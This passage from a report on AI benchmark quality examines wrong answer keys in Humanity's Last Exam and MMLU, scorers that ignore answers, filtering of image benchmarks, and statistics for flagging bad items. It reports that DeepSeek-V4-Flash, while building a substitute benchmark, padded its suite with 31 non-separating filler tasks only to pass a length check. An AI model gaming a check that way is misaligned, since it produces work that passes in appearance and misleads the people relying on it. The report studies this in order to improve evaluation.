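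The designers whose items failed most often also tended to write items that separated the panel's models less well (correlation −0.62). This evidence is weak because there were only six designers. GPT-5 mini did best on both measures, and without it the correlation would be about −0.15.

### Whether the evidence and the ability matter

Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once*, asked reviewers more directly about the faults that make an item a placeholder. Their system, BenchHarness, uses several agents to turn existing datasets into new benchmarks. One of its items shows a photograph of a German Shepherd and asks how a farm could reassign the dog's herding duties. The model has to recognise the breed and know what such dogs traditionally did. If the question named the breed, the model wouldn't need the photograph.

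Two reviewers applied two tests to 50 items from each of 16 benchmarks. An item passed the evidence test if something specific in the text, image or audio helped with understanding the question or finding the answer. It passed the ability test if at least one step of a reasonable solution required the ability the benchmark was meant to measure. An item failed a test if either reviewer rejected it. Of the 800 items, seven failed the evidence test and three failed the ability test, giving pass rates of 99.1% and 99.6%.

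These tests are fairly lenient, since the evidence only has to contribute and a single step is enough. They also depend on the reviewers' opinion of how someone would solve the item. Replacing the evidence with noise, as in FactoryBench, would show whether models need it.

The high pass rates also come after a lot of filtering. In a test on three of the benchmarks, BenchHarness's final review accepted an average of 76.7% of candidate items. When a simpler agent replaced the part of the system that designs and writes items, the same review accepted only 18.8%.

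Xiong and colleagues also had single agents build the same three benchmarks without BenchHarness, and two judging models scored the results out of 100. One of the benchmarks tests whether a model can tell when a recording contains enough information to answer a question. Without BenchHarness, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's items for this benchmark scored 99.8 for format and 100 for use of the evidence, but only 61.4 for testing the intended ability. With BenchHarness, the ability score rose to 89.2. These scores are less reliable than human reviews would be, but the gap between the format and ability scores is large, and a schema check would not have detected it.

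### Answer keys that the scorer never used

A question can require the right ability and still test nothing if the scorer ignores the answer. In *EVALBUILDER*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave five models up to 16 hours each to build a cheap substitute for SWE-bench Verified, and the same amount of time to build one for Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks. Each substitute was to have about 50 tasks and rank ten models in the same order as the original. The five models building the substitutes could see the original scores of seven of the ten ranked models.

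The researchers measured how well each suite separated the models by its spread ratio:

spread ratio = standard deviation of scores on the new suite / standard deviation of scores on the original

A ratio of 1 means the new suite separates the models as widely as the original does. Six of the ten suites had a ratio below 0.5. A high ratio does not guarantee quality, because one suite with a ratio of 3.9 ordered only 40% of model pairs correctly. The best suite ordered 69% correctly, and five ordered less than 50% correctly, though the researchers counted ties as errors.

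GPT-5.4's substitute for Terminal-Bench had the lowest ratio, 0.057. One of its tasks is to write a Python function that merges overlapping intervals, so that (1,3), (2,4) and (7,8) become (1,4) and (7,8). The question and its reference answer are both reasonable, but the scoring program has no rule for the task and never uses the reference answer. It gives 0.1 to any answer that isn't empty, and all ten models scored 0.1. A code review task in the same suite has the same fault.

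The program has only six branches for scoring specific tasks. If each branch covers one task, most of the suite gave every model the same score, which would explain the tiny spread. Even a task with its own branch can be scored poorly. In one such task, the model has to fix a function that returns a repeated value when it should return the value's position. The program awards most of the marks for certain keywords and for code that contains "return i", without running the code.

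Before accepting a suite, EvalBuilder's software checked that it had at least 40 tasks, that the seven visible models had answered at least 80% of them, that the designer had edited the scoring program, and that the results gave a valid rank correlation. The software did not check whether each task had a scoring rule.

The minimum length even encouraged one designer to add filler. While building a substitute for SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek-V4-Flash picked nine tasks whose scores matched the original ranking well. The software rejected the suite as too short, so the model met the minimum by adding 31 tasks on which all seven visible models had scored the same. Those tasks might separate other models, but they contributed nothing to the ranking they were supposed to reproduce. The suite ordered 90% of the visible pairs correctly, as did a 50-task version the model submitted later. When Zhu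 and colleagues collected new answers, the figure fell to 55% for the visible pairs and 43% for pairs drawn from all ten models.

These suites show that a capable model can write a good question, a good reference answer and a working program without connecting them. Because the suites were made for an experiment and are not in public use, they don't show how common such items are in released benchmarks.

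### How PULSE turned defects into gates

Ding, Ai and colleagues (2026) built the checks in *Taking the Pulse of Enterprise Workflows* from faults they had found, whereas EvalBuilder's checks were set in advance. Their benchmark, PULSE, has 1,573 questions about 30 invented software projects, each with chat messages, meeting transcripts, documents and code changes. A typical question asks which promises made during planning were still open on a certain date. Rules compute the answer keys from each project's records.

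During development, the team read the generated questions and keys and traced each defect to its cause. They wrote an automated check, or gate, for every class of defect so that it could not return unnoticed. The software won't release a project's questions until all 19 gates pass.

Several gates check content as well as form. One requires every promise in a key to have a checkable result, such as a code change or a new version of a document, so "I'll keep you posted" doesn't qualify. The rules dropped 4,913 sentences for lack of such a result and kept 2,017 promises. Another gate guards against duplicates by preventing two question types from having the same key. A third rejects empty keys, so a null agent can't get full credit by returning an empty list.

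All 19 gates pass on all 30 projects, which was guaranteed because the software releases nothing that fails. The released questions are therefore free of the defects the gates can detect, but they may have others. Some gates also pass because they have nothing to check. One gate compares PULSE's groups of similar bugs with questions from the dataset PULSE is based on, but that dataset has such questions for only two projects. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that the gate passes trivially on the other 28. Another gate requires every question about a reversed decision to have a different date, and it presumably has nothing to check in the 11 projects without reversals. Together these account for 39 of the 570 passes.

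None of the gates tests whether a question needs the intended ability, but the team ran separate experiments on this. A simple program that lists plausible records, without working out which are still valid, scored 13.1 out of 100 on the main measure. The best of four agents that had to search for their evidence scored 31.4. Claude Code, a more advanced searching agent, scored 52.7 in a pilot on five of the projects. The model behind the four agents scored 66.9 when it was given exactly the documents it needed. Performance therefore depends heavily on the documents, whereas the evidence in a placeholder item makes little difference.

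The results are less reassuring on a secondary measure, which scores details attached to the items in an answer, such as which code change fixed a bug. The simple program scored 51.2 and the best of the four agents scored 19.5, although Claude Code reached 71.4 on its five projects. The comparison is unfair to the four agents, because the program reads the structured records directly while they have to work from the raw documents. Still, a high score on this measure alone would be poor evidence that a system understands a project.

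### Sixteen models as benchmark designers

Kalelioğlu (2026) reports in *Agentic IT* that the analyst firm AIMultiple tested whether models would check their own scorers. The firm asked 16 models to build two benchmarks each, one for turning plain-language questions into database queries and one for choosing and using software functions. Each model had to write at least 24 test cases and a scorer, run four named models twice on every case, and show that the benchmark met suitable quality standards. A program and a panel of judging models then graded the results against criteria that the models building the benchmarks couldn't see.

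All 32 submissions passed the checks on files and size. Every result was backed by a saved response, and every scorer reproduced its published numbers when the firm reran it. But no submission showed that blank answers score close to zero or that its own reference answers get full marks. None included a test of whether models could answer without the database description or the list of functions. In 20 submissions, the strongest and weakest models scored less than 20 points apart.

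This doesn't mean the scorers were broken. Every scorer's output changed when the firm deleted or corrupted some of the saved responses, so none of them was ignoring the responses entirely. But that test would not catch every fault in a scorer, and the designers had published their results without ruling out the others.

The blank-answer and correct-answer tests catch different faults. FieldWorkArena's validator, which accepted any message, would pass a correct-answer test but fail a blank-answer test if the blank answer arrived as an empty object. In GPT-5.4's interval task, the correct answer would expose the fault by scoring 0.1 instead of 1. The transport protocol item would pass both tests because its scorer works. A blind test, which hides the question, would expose the item's fault because option B is still the obvious choice.

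The models may have been able to run these tests but needed an instruction to do so. AIMultiple's main prompt left the choice of quality checks to them. In a pilot with GPT-5.5, one version of the prompt named all three scorer tests, and the model ran them for both benchmarks. Kalelioğlu notes that the study tried only one such prompt, so it is unknown whether other models would respond the same way.

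## Humanity's Last Exam: questions selected because models failed them

A scorer can give a blank answer zero and the reference answer full marks, yet still penalise good work if the reference answer is wrong. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 hard academic questions, has many disputed or wrong answer keys. This may be partly because its makers kept only questions that leading models had got wrong.

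### How the makers chose the questions

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, and Scale AI, the maker of SWE-bench Pro, built the exam because older tests had become too easy for models. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), which they published in *Nature* with the exam's contributors, reports that models score over 90% on MMLU, leaving little room to compare them.

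*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) drew its questions from nearly 1,000 experts, who supplied a short answer and a rationale for each. Several leading models tried every question before any reviewer saw it. A question that called for a written answer went forward only if all the models got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could go forward even if one model answered correctly, since that might be a lucky guess. The team logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Human review reduced these to 2,500.

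The reviewers' instructions called for precise questions with a single, objectively correct answer. In the first round, reviewers rated the questions and suggested improvements. In the second, organisers and experienced reviewers chose the best. But reviewers did not have to verify a rationale fully if that would take more than five minutes. This was practical, because few people can check a specialist's proof or chemical synthesis quickly, but it meant that a wrong answer could get through if the question was clear and the rationale looked plausible.

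After releasing the exam, its makers used models with web search to find and remove questions that were too easy to look up. Scale Labs reports that they replaced some of these with questions from a backup pool. This step could not catch a question whose answer key contradicts information on the web, because a model that found that information would be marked wrong.

### Why the filter favours wrong keys

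One question in the exam is about speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a second model draft its text. The main model accepts each drafted word with a probability that depends on how likely the word is under each model. The question asks for the expected acceptance rate when both models are the same. The original answer key said it was below 1, because differences in how the hardware does the calculations can slightly change the results. In theory the rate is exactly 1, because identical models assign every word the same probability. A model that gave the theoretical answer would be marked wrong, which would help the question get into the exam.

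As a hypothetical example, suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have wrong answer keys. Models fail 95% of those 50, because they rarely make the same mistake as the question's author, and 10% of the 950 sound questions. The filter keeps about 48 questions with wrong keys and 95 sound ones, so the share with wrong keys rises from 5% of submissions to about a third of the questions kept.

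In general,

share of wrong keys after the filter = w × f / (w × f + (1 − w) × s)

where w is the share of submissions with wrong keys, f is the rate at which models fail those, and s is the rate at which they fail the sound ones. The result depends heavily on s. With w and f as before:

| Sound questions that models fail (s) | Questions that survive, out of 1,000 | Share with wrong keys |
|---|---|---|
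| 90% | about 902 | 5% |
| 50% | about 522 | 9% |
| 10% | about 142 | 33% |
| 2% | about 66 | 71% |

The filter does little harm if nearly every submission is too hard for the models. As models get better at answering sound questions, flawed questions make up a larger share of those that remain. Adding more models to the filter has a similar effect, because each one removes the additional sound questions it can answer but few questions with wrong answer keys.

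About 19% of the exam's logged attempts produced a question that stumped the models. If each attempt were a separate question, and human review left the share of wrong answer keys unchanged, an error rate of 29% in the finished exam would require wrong keys in only about 6% of submissions. Neither assumption is quite right, because question writers could revise a question and try again, and reviewers presumably caught some errors. But this rough calculation shows that the exam could have had a high error rate even if the experts who wrote it were careful.

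### FutureHouse's review and the makers' reply

In July 2025, FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, estimated that 29 ± 3.7% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions had answers that conflicted directly with published evidence. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity’s Last Exam*, reports that the review covered 321 questions and used both FutureHouse's agent and independent experts. About half of the answers had support in the literature, and about a fifth depended on interpretation.

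One question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The official answer is oganesson, an artificial element. FutureHouse objected that scientists have made only five atoms of it, that it may be a solid, and that published figures for the Earth's noble gases exclude it. Another question asks how long a pharmacist may use a single-dose ampule after opening it in a sterile environment. The official answer is one hour, but FutureHouse and an outside expert read the relevant standard as setting that limit for vials and requiring ampules to be used immediately.

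An answer key that conflicts with published evidence isn't necessarily wrong, because papers can be wrong or describe different conditions. FutureHouse also relied partly on its own product to find the conflicts. It published a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks, which The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* describes as a vetted version of the exam.

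Phan and colleagues, who made the exam, responded in a later version of their paper, estimating that experts disagree with 15.4% of the answers in the public exam. For a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions like the one FutureHouse had examined, they put the rate at about 18%. It rose to 25% when a single dissenting expert was enough to flag a question, a rule they considered close to FutureHouse's. The choice of rule therefore explains much of the gap between their 18% and FutureHouse's 29%.

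The makers also argued that such disagreement is normal in expert-level benchmarks, especially on health. That is a fair point about medicine, but their instructions required each question to have one objectively correct answer. If experts can't agree on the answer, the question doesn't meet that standard, even if its answer key is defensible.

FutureHouse attributed the high error rate to the rule that models had to get the questions wrong. The error rates alone can't confirm this, because the reviewers didn't check the submissions that models had answered correctly. If those had wrong answer keys as often, the rule would not explain the high error rate.

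### HLE-Verified

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. They work at Alibaba, whose Qwen models are also tested on the exam. In the first stage, outside experts judged each question, answer and rationale, and several models attempted the question eight times. Alibaba's reviewers then weighed both kinds of evidence and accepted a question only if they had positive reasons to trust it. Only 668 questions (27%) passed unchanged.

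The second stage covered faulty questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science. Two expert teams independently proposed corrections, models suggested others, and Alibaba's experts settled on a final version that had to test the same thing as the original. This produced 1,143 revised questions (46%). The remaining 689 (28%) stayed uncertain, often because checking them required rarer expertise or depended on an unstated assumption.

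These figures do not mean that 73% of the exam was wrong. Many uncertain questions may be sound, and some revisions fixed only the rationale, which the scorer never uses. To measure the effect on scores, Zhai and colleagues therefore looked separately at text-only questions where they had changed the question or the answer:

| Model | All text questions, original | All text questions, HLE-Verified | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, HLE-Verified |
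|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

The gains in the paper's text differ from those in its table by up to about a point, so small differences here mean little. Qwen gained about as much as its competitors, which is some reassurance that Alibaba's interest in the outcome didn't skew the results.

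For most models, the overall gain is about 26% of the gain on the changed questions, so roughly a quarter of the items in the text-only exam had a changed question or answer. Some of the changes fixed unclear notation or missing conditions rather than a wrong answer key, but among faults in the answers themselves, an incorrect answer was the most common in every subject.

The table also offers indirect evidence about the filter. If a sound question had to be hard to enter the exam, but one with a wrong key could be easy, then questions with corrected keys should be easier than the rest. Based on the 26% figure, Grok scored an estimated 24% on the unchanged questions, compared with 43% on the changed ones after correction. DeepSeek scored about 31% and 47%, and GPT-5.2 about 40% and 52%. Only Gemini's two scores were nearly equal.

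One corrected question fits this explanation. It describes a patient with a complete paralysis of the oculomotor nerve, which controls most of the eye's movements, and asks where the damage is. The original answer was the reticular formation, a diffuse network in the brainstem. Zhai and colleagues changed it to the midbrain, where the nerve begins. The corrected answer is textbook anatomy, so the error in the answer key may well have made the question hard.

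The easier questions could have other explanations. Models helped with the repairs, which may have shifted the new answer keys towards answers that models tend to give. The unchanged group also seems to include the uncertain questions, and some of those probably still have wrong keys that lower scores. The filter would produce this pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove that the filter caused it.

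### Whether the exam can still rank models

The harshest conclusion from these reviews would be that an exam with so many bad keys measures nothing. That doesn't follow. A model's expected score is

score = (1 − w) × p + w × m

where w is now the share of wrong keys in the exam, p is the model's accuracy on the sound questions, and m is how often its answer happens to match a wrong key. If m is close to zero for two models, the wrong keys lower both scores and narrow the gap between them, but they don't change the order. With wrong keys on 29% of the questions, a gap of 20 points on the sound ones would shrink to about 14.

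The HLE-Verified results fit this account. The corrections raised every model's overall score by 8 to 12 points but left the order unchanged, except for breaking one tie. On the changed questions alone, the order shifted, and GPT-5.2 rose from third to first. The raw exam therefore ranked these models reasonably well overall but was a poor measure of how many of its questions they could answer.

The exam separated models less well when it was new. The best score on the full set in early 2025 was 8%, partly because some of the models tested had also been used to filter the questions. Phan and colleagues warned that small changes near zero were weak evidence of progress. A year later Gemini 3 Pro scored twice as high as Grok, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

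Scores have since risen much further. In November 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on the exam with tools. If 29% of the keys were wrong, a model that never matched a wrong key could score at most 71%. So either the true error rate for the whole exam is lower than FutureHouse's figure for chemistry and biology, or the model sometimes gives wrong answers that match the keys. Both are plausible. The answers are public, so a model could recall them or look them up, as with SWE-bench.

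Such a rise would be impossible if most keys were wrong and models couldn't reproduce them. But as models solve more of the sound questions, wrong keys account for a larger share of their failures, just as they became more common when the original filter kept only questions that models failed. If 15.4% of the keys were wrong, in line with the makers' estimate of disagreement, and Fable 5.2 never matched them, they would account for about 60% of the questions it missed. At this level, one model's lead of a few points over another could come from memorised keys.

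### HLE-Diamond

The makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, half of them test reasoning and half test knowledge. The firm runs each question once, without tools, and a language model compares the answer with the key. Artificial Analysis now lists the original exam among its legacy evaluations.

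In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the top three scores on HLE-Diamond were 68% for Claude Opus 5.5, 64% for GPT-6 Astra and 60% for Claude Fable 5.1. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had the best overall result among models that developers have released for download or plan to, scored 37%. These differences are large enough to show that HLE-Diamond separates current models, though its scores are not directly comparable with those on the original exam.

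The top two models, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, tied at 78% on the reasoning questions, so Opus 5.5's whole lead comes from the knowledge questions, where it scored 58% and GPT-6 Astra scored 50%. The knowledge scores may be lower because the facts are obscure. More of the answer keys may also be wrong, since the oganesson and ampule questions both test knowledge. Only checking the answers can settle this, but unusual patterns of responses across many models can suggest which ones to check first.

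Selecting questions by model failure is still common, sometimes in a milder form. For its current index, Artificial Analysis started with 70 research-level physics questions from the CritPt v2 benchmark and dropped the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. The questions had been revised, which should reduce errors, but any question with a wrong answer key would almost certainly be among the 40 that remain. If three of the original 70 had wrong keys and all three remained, the share of questions with wrong keys would rise from 4% to 7.5%.

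## Eighteen image-and-text benchmarks: calibration and items that separate no models

*Humanity's Last Exam* excluded questions that models could answer. Most benchmarks keep them, and as models improve, a growing share of the items become too easy to distinguish one model from another. Calibration should show which items still distinguish between models. *MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) calibrated 18 widely used benchmarks that pair a question with an image. The items include school science diagrams, university exam questions with figures, medical scans and photographs of objects to count.

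The 18 benchmarks have 23,250 items in total. Yuan and colleagues ran them on 12 models from five companies, ranging from cheap to flagship. On 49.7% of the items, the models' average accuracy was above 90%. All 12 models got 695 items (3%) wrong. Reviewers confirmed that 27.8% of these, or about 193, were defective. Some had a wrong answer key, some were ambiguous, and on others the scorer could not match a correct answer to the key. The other 502 may be difficult, or may have faults that nobody noticed.

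### From 23,250 items to 7,262

Yuan and colleagues then filtered the items in three stages. The first was a blind test, in which five lighter models answered each question eight times without the image. The models got 66.7% right on AI2D, the set of science diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, the set of university questions. The team dropped an item if the models' average accuracy was above 50%, or above 80% for yes-or-no questions.

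| Reason for removal | Items removed | Items left |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable without the image | 9,465 | 13,785 |
| Average accuracy above 90% with the image | 4,954 | 8,831 |
| Confirmed defect | 1,569 | 7,262 |

About 11,560 of the original items were above the 90% line, but only 4,954 of them reached the second filter, so the blind test must have removed the other 6,600 or so. More than half of the items that looked too easy were ones that models could usually answer without the picture.

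The blind test probably missed other items that models can answer without the image. If two of the five models always answer an item correctly without the image and the other three never do, the average is 40% and the item stays. A stronger model may also answer correctly without images that these five needed, as GPT-5.6 did without the questions on the Ukrainian exam.

For the third stage, the team wrote five rules for spotting suspicious items, such as those where most responses agreed on an answer other than the key. The rules flagged 5,477 items. Five judging models reviewed these, and people checked every item that at least three of the models marked as faulty. Of the 1,569 confirmed defects, at most 193 were in items where no model's answer matched the key. A search limited to items that every model fails would therefore have missed nearly nine in ten of the defective items.

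### What the smaller set gains

Yuan and colleagues compared 27 models on the original pool and on the items they kept. The models' ranking hardly changed (rank correlation 0.98), although Claude Haiku 4.5 fell four places and GPT-5 fell three. The average score dropped by 20.3 points. Part of that drop was inevitable, because removing items that nearly every model gets right lowers the average whether or not those items have other flaws.

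The team also reports that MMGist separates models 78% better. This figure is the increase in the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the models' scores divided by their mean. In the published scores, the standard deviation rose by only about 20%, from 9.8 to 11.7 points. The rest of the increase comes from dividing by a lower mean.

Wider gaps between scores don't necessarily make a ranking more certain. Suppose one model beats another by four items on a test of 100, and both get the same 50 easy items right. Deleting them doubles the lead from 4 percentage points to 8, but the evidence for it is still the same four items.

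The clearer benefits are less computation and greater validity. MMGist has 69% fewer items, and a single run of one mid-sized model on all 18 benchmarks took 775 hours of processor time. A score on MMGist is better evidence that a model used the image. On the expert knowledge questions, the models' average fell from 72.9% to 40.3%.

### Everyone passes, or everyone fails

When every reference model gets an item right, the calibration can't show whether the item would separate weaker models. Yuan and colleagues' 90% accuracy cutoff also removes some items whose scores vary. With 12 models and eight attempts each, an item has 96 responses. If one model fails all eight times and the other 11 always succeed, accuracy is 91.7% and the cutoff removes the item. That item doesn't help rank the best models, but it could help someone choose among cheap ones.

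An item that every model fails has no variation either, because it is either very hard or broken. *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical benchmarks, lists 107 questions that all 12 of its models missed. One refers to a figure that isn't in the dataset. In another, typing errors have garbled the correct option. In a third, every model would first assess the patient and call for help, but the answer marked correct is to check the pulse. No clinician ruled on these questions, so we can only suspect that they are broken.

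### An interval from 12 models

Calibration can also be uninformative when the items do vary, because there are too few reference models. Suppose 12 models take a benchmark and one item has an item-total correlation of 0.4, which looks respectable. The usual way to find a confidence interval is to convert the correlation r to a scale on which its error is roughly normal:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

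For r = 0.4, z is 0.424. Its standard error is 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of models, so with 12 models it is 1/3. The 95% interval for z is 0.424 ± 1.96/3, or −0.23 to 1.08. Converted back to correlations, this is −0.23 to 0.79, so the item may be excellent, useless or slightly harmful.

| Number of models | 95% interval for an observed correlation of 0.4 |
|---|---|
| 12 | −0.23 to 0.79 |
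| 25 | 0.01 to 0.69 |
| 60 | 0.16 to 0.59 |
| 114 | 0.23 to 0.54 |

With 12 models, only correlations above about 0.58 or below about −0.58 can be distinguished from zero. In a benchmark of 1,000 worthless items, about 25 would still exceed the upper limit by chance and look good. These limits are approximate because right-or-wrong scores are far from normally distributed.

They also assume that the models are independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how far this is from true when nine models label the same 1,000 items. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

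effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

where k is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation. For nine models the result is 2.18. By the same formula, 12 models would have 2.26 effective votes, and no number of similar models could exceed 2.56.

Those figures apply to voting and don't carry over directly to item-total correlations, where two models of similar ability should get many of the same items right. But near-copies still add little to a calibration. If 12 models gave only as much information as six independent ones, the interval around 0.4 would run from −0.61 to 0.91. At least eight of Yuan and colleagues' 12 models came from a company with another model on the panel. Land and Bikel limited this problem by choosing their 114 models so that no two had patterns of right and wrong answers that correlated at 0.8 or more.

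### Finding bad items from response patterns

Responses from enough varied models can show reviewers which items to check. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) start from the common practice of summarizing a model by its average score. They prove that if this score contains everything the responses reveal about the model's ability, then the items must measure a single ability, and each must follow the item response formula with the same discrimination. A model that gets one item right is then more likely to get any other item right, so no two items should have a negative correlation. An item that correlates weakly or negatively with the rest breaks this pattern, and an expert should read it.

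The team applied this to nine benchmarks, using 40 to 91 models for each, and had experts inspect the 50 most suspicious items in each benchmark. At best, 84% of the 50 had a real flaw. One question from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, asks for the total price of some popsicles and ice cream bars. The answer is seven dollars, but the scorer accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00". In a Thai exam, scanning software had misread a 7 as a 3, so none of the options was correct.

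The 84% should be compared with the share of flawed questions in a random sample. When reviewers checked the first 100 GSM8K questions, about 30 were invalid, nearly all because of the scorer, so a random 50 of them would have included about 15 invalid questions. The method also misses some flawed questions. In a test on GSM8K questions that earlier reviewers had marked as invalid, no single statistic found them all, and different statistics found different ones.

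More models from more organisations made the flags more accurate. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, far more than most benchmark makers use.

*Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue, 2026) describes a newer statistic that should work better with small panels. For each pair of items, it measures how much of the variation in one can be explained by a rising function of the other, keeping the sign of the relationship. These results are averaged for each item over all the other items, and a low average marks the item for review.

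The method's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random bad item as more suspicious than a random good one, was 0.91 on high school mathematics, 0.87 on GSM8K and 0.86 on five MMLU subjects. The method also ranked among the best in trials with only 50 respondents and 200 items. But averaging the plain correlations between items gave AUCs of 0.89, 0.87 and 0.87, so the new statistic adds little on these benchmarks.

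All of these scores may be too high. Some of the lists of known bad items came from Truong and colleagues' review, in which experts read only the items with suspicious correlations. A bad item with normal correlations would therefore have counted as good, which favours any method that uses correlations.

### When one ability is not enough

A sound item can look bad if it measures a different ability from its neighbours. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) allows for this by giving each model more than one ability. With two, the item response formula becomes

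P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d)))

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's two abilities, a₁ and a₂ are how much the item depends on each, and d sets its difficulty.

Ai2, a research institute, fitted its statistical model to the results of 100 language models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, without specifying what each benchmark was meant to measure. Two main abilities emerged, which matched general reasoning and safety.

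Some benchmarks were in the wrong category. BBQ tests whether models rely on social stereotypes, and developers usually count it as a safety benchmark. In one question, a grandfather and grandson try to book an Uber, and the model has to keep track of who did what. BBQ scores correlated at 0.85 with reasoning and −0.06 with safety, so a low score may mean that a model mixed up the people in the question rather than that it is prejudiced.

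WMDP, which tests for dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, is a harder case for the single-ability method. It gives credit to models that lack the knowledge or refuse to provide it, and its scores correlated at −0.89 with reasoning. Truong and colleagues' method would probably flag many WMDP items as having wrong answer keys if they were mixed into a set of reasoning questions. Hardy and colleagues warn that their statistic can also flag too many items when a test measures several abilities, and suggest applying it within each topic.

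When an analysis adds abilities, it can be hard to work out what they are. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) analyses HarmBench, a test of whether models comply with harmful requests, and finds that one ability is too few to explain the results, but it can't identify what the additional ones measure. Ai2's labels fit its benchmarks well, but it notes that a different set of benchmarks might produce different abilities, and all of its models date from March 2025 or earlier.

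### Sixty-three wrong keys in MMLU

Another way to find wrong answer keys is to look for questions where strong models all give the same answer and it differs from the key. Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder did this in a preprint of 1 December 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), they ran four models each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 5,406 MMLU questions.

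On 69 questions, all 12 models gave the same answer, and it differed from the key. Yue and Vance could settle 63 of these, and the key was wrong every time. The models' answer was right on 61. Of the remaining two questions, one had no fully correct option, and the experts chose a third option for the other. MMLU-Redux, an earlier expert review, had already identified 34 of the wrong keys, and the other 29 were new.

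One question asks how importing a Chinese-made entertainment system affects US net exports and GDP. The marked answer is that both fall, but all 12 models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. The models were right, because an import is subtracted from GDP only to cancel out the spending on it. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) gives a plainer example from MMLU. That question asks for a biotic factor (one involving living things) in population growth. The marked answer is the destruction of the ozone layer, although another option is a sudden loss of animal food.

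At least 91% of Yue and Vance's suspects had a wrong key, whereas only 27.8% of the items that every model failed in the MMGist study had a confirmed defect. The main reason is probably that Yue and Vance required the models to agree on an answer. Models that fail a very hard question may choose different wrong answers. If 12 models guessed independently among three wrong options, they would all pick the same one about once in 177,000 tries. Models are not independent, but their agreement still needs an explanation, and a wrong key is often the simplest.

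The models can also share a mistake. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that four models from different families all missed the key on six of the 198 questions in GPQA, an advanced science benchmark. On four of the six, the key was right and the models' errors had a common cause. In one, the models gave the heat of a reaction per mole, while the key gives it per gram. Changing the key whenever the models agreed would have introduced four errors, so an expert still has to decide whether a key is wrong.

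Checking for unanimous answers also misses most wrong keys. The 5,406 questions included 85 whose keys MMLU-Redux had already corrected. All 12 models agreed on an answer other than the original key for only 34 of these, so the check would have missed the other 51 (60%). It misses an error if even one model answers differently from the rest, as a model would if it had memorised the wrong key from a public copy of MMLU.

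### How many benchmarks have lost their spread

The items in MMGist came from image benchmarks, but text benchmarks have the same problem. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, examined 60 of them. It calls a benchmark saturated if the best models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score anyone can expect, and stagnated if they are indistinguishable but far from that score.

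Their index compares the gap between the first and fifth models with the standard error (SE) of that gap:

R = (score of 1st − score of 5th) / SE

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 when the five models are tied and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the team calls high, and 14 of those reached 0.9.

These counts depend on how the team calculated the standard error. A few benchmarks had hundreds of thousands of items and would have dominated the results, so Akhtar and colleagues treated a test of n items as if it had only √n. Take a benchmark of 1,000 items where the best model scores 95% and the fifth scores 92%. With √n, the standard error is 6.2 points and the index is 0.79, which counts as high. With all 1,000 items, the standard error is 1.1 points, the index is below 0.001, and an ordinary significance test shows a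 clear difference between the two models.

When the team checked this choice by using the full number of items, the benchmarks kept roughly the same order (correlation 0.92), but only 18.3% stayed in the same category. The index is therefore more reliable for comparing benchmarks than for counting how many are saturated.

Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated, though the trend was not statistically significant. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because of the saturation formula. Benchmarks with private test sets were no less saturated than public ones, but only four of the 60 were private.

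A high index does not show that models have mastered the task. The test with arbitrary answer keys from the start of this report would typically have an index of about 0.9, because the top five of its ten chance scores are close together. The index uses the best observed score as the ceiling, so readers need to see the scores themselves to distinguish saturation from stagnation.

### Tests that every system should pass

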